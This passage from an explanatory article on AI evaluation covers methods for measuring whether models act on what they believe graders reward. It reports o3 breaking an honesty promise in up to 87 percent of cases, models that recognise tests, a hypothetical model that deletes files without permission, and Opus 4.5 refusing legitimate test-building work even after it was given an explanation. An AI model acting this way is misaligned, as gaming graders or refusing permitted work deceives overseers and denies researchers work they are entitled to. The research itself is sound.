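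The researchers describe an imaginary world in which graders and users have conflicting preferences. For example, the grader of coding tasks prefers one way of writing a loop and users prefer another. A language model breaks this description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents for each party, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers train one copy of the model on these and a second copy on a matching set with the preferences reversed, then give both copies the same tasks. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ, and the size of the difference measures how far the model acts on what it thinks graders reward.

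The documents describe what graders and users want but never how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate behaviour it had read about. Anthropic had earlier trained models on documents in which Claude either often exploits flaws in its tasks or never does. That is a good way to study imitation, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of beliefs about graders. The documents give graders and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only what graders like may assume that users like it too. This happened when Højmark and colleagues changed one party's preference at a time, so they couldn't tell whom the model was trying to please.

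Testers could state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one example, gpt-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code users were supposed to prefer. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to rule out recognition either. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

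To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a part of its training without safety training. The model promised a supervisor to be honest, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

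| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

When Højmark and colleagues combine results from different tasks, they compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two copies, the measure is

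gap = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]

For the promise, this gives about 0.75 for the earlier version and 4.2 for the later one. The belief that graders reward finishing the task therefore doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later.

A tester who saw only the copy that broke its promise 9 percent of the time might have called the later model fairly honest. Comparing the copies shows how much that honesty depended on what the model believed about graders. The comparison can show this even if both copies know they are being tested, because recognition they share can't by itself produce the difference between them. This comes closer than any animal experiment could to showing what the subject would have done if it had thought the tester wanted something else.

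The method can't measure how often users will encounter broken promises, because neither copy is the model that the developer would release. As a side effect, both sets of training documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version well below its original rate, probably because reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tried, and in some of those the models rarely recalled what they had learned.

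A planted belief may also be weaker than one the model acquired in the usual way. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used the same kind of training to try to stop models that learn to exploit their tasks from becoming misaligned more broadly, and it didn't work. The paper tested whether a model kept to a planted belief in a debate and after criticising its own answer, among other checks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model once to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as true, instead of training it separately for each fact. This method came close to separate training on some tests of belief and fell short on others, though it improved with training on more facts.

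The method might become less effective as models learn about it. A reader of the LessWrong post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether it works partly because no developer has yet used it in training, so models haven't learned to discount their training documents. The team has published its documents online, and later models trained on them could learn that graders with strong preferences about loops are a sign of an experiment.

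### Blinding a subject that reasons

Blinding worked on Clever Hans because his cue came from the questioner, and testers can do something similar with models. In the UK institute's simulations, the evaluator's instructions said its ultimate goal was to find misalignment, so it sometimes turned a harmless task into a worrying one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to do pupils' homework. The team then removed the goal from the instructions for some tasks, much as one might not tell a dog's handler where the drugs are. Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer of those tasks afterwards, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

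Keeping the tester ignorant doesn't help when the clue is in the task. The team whose dogs had learned to smell the dipstick could solve the problem by treating every urine sample the same way. But a model may suspect a test because someone has asked it to make a safety monitor less sensitive, and the tester can't remove that request because it is what they want to study. Making such requests common in ordinary work would remove the clue, but few developers would do that just to improve a test.

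Models can also object to the methods testers use to mislead them. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models in a test would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing concerns about tricking models, until the researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

### How to tell whether a correction works

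A correction should first succeed on a model whose true behaviour the experimenters know. They could train a model to delete files without permission in 5 percent of tasks unless it suspects a test, then give it to testers who don't know the figure. If the testers use steering or replays and estimate a rate near 5 percent, the method works on that model. The three models that Højmark and colleagues trained to please different parties served this purpose for beliefs about graders. Success would still be weaker evidence about ordinary models, because a deliberately trained habit may be simpler than one that develops by itself.

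Testers also need to check whether steering damages the model. They can apply it in real sessions where neither the model's reasoning nor its internal activity suggests that it suspects a test. If the steering removes only awareness, it should change almost nothing there. If the model also deletes more files in those sessions, some of the change the testers saw in the test probably came from damage.

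The most convincing result would be a successful prediction of misconduct in real use. Before release, the tester would publish the expected rate with and without the correction, then compare both with the observed rate. For the invented model, the predicted rate is 1.0 percent without a correction and 4.5 percent with a good one. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 340 trials and 340 real sessions would be enough to tell these apart. Ranking several models correctly would not be enough, because Hsu and Arnesen's uncorrected test already ranked models fairly well while getting their success rates wrong.

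Testers would have to get the prediction right again for each new model, because the size of the effect can change quickly. peralice's line about testing had a much larger effect on Claude Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, so a correction that was right for Fable 5.1 would have been far too small for Fable 5.2.

Predictions about rare misconduct are much harder to check. If the two predictions were 0.010 and 0.045 percent, testers would need about 35,000 real sessions to tell them apart, and someone would have to judge every session correctly. For misconduct that no model has yet committed in real use, such as sabotaging its developer's safety research, testers have no real rate to compare the prediction with. They could only assume that a correction that works for deleted files and broken promises also works for sabotage.
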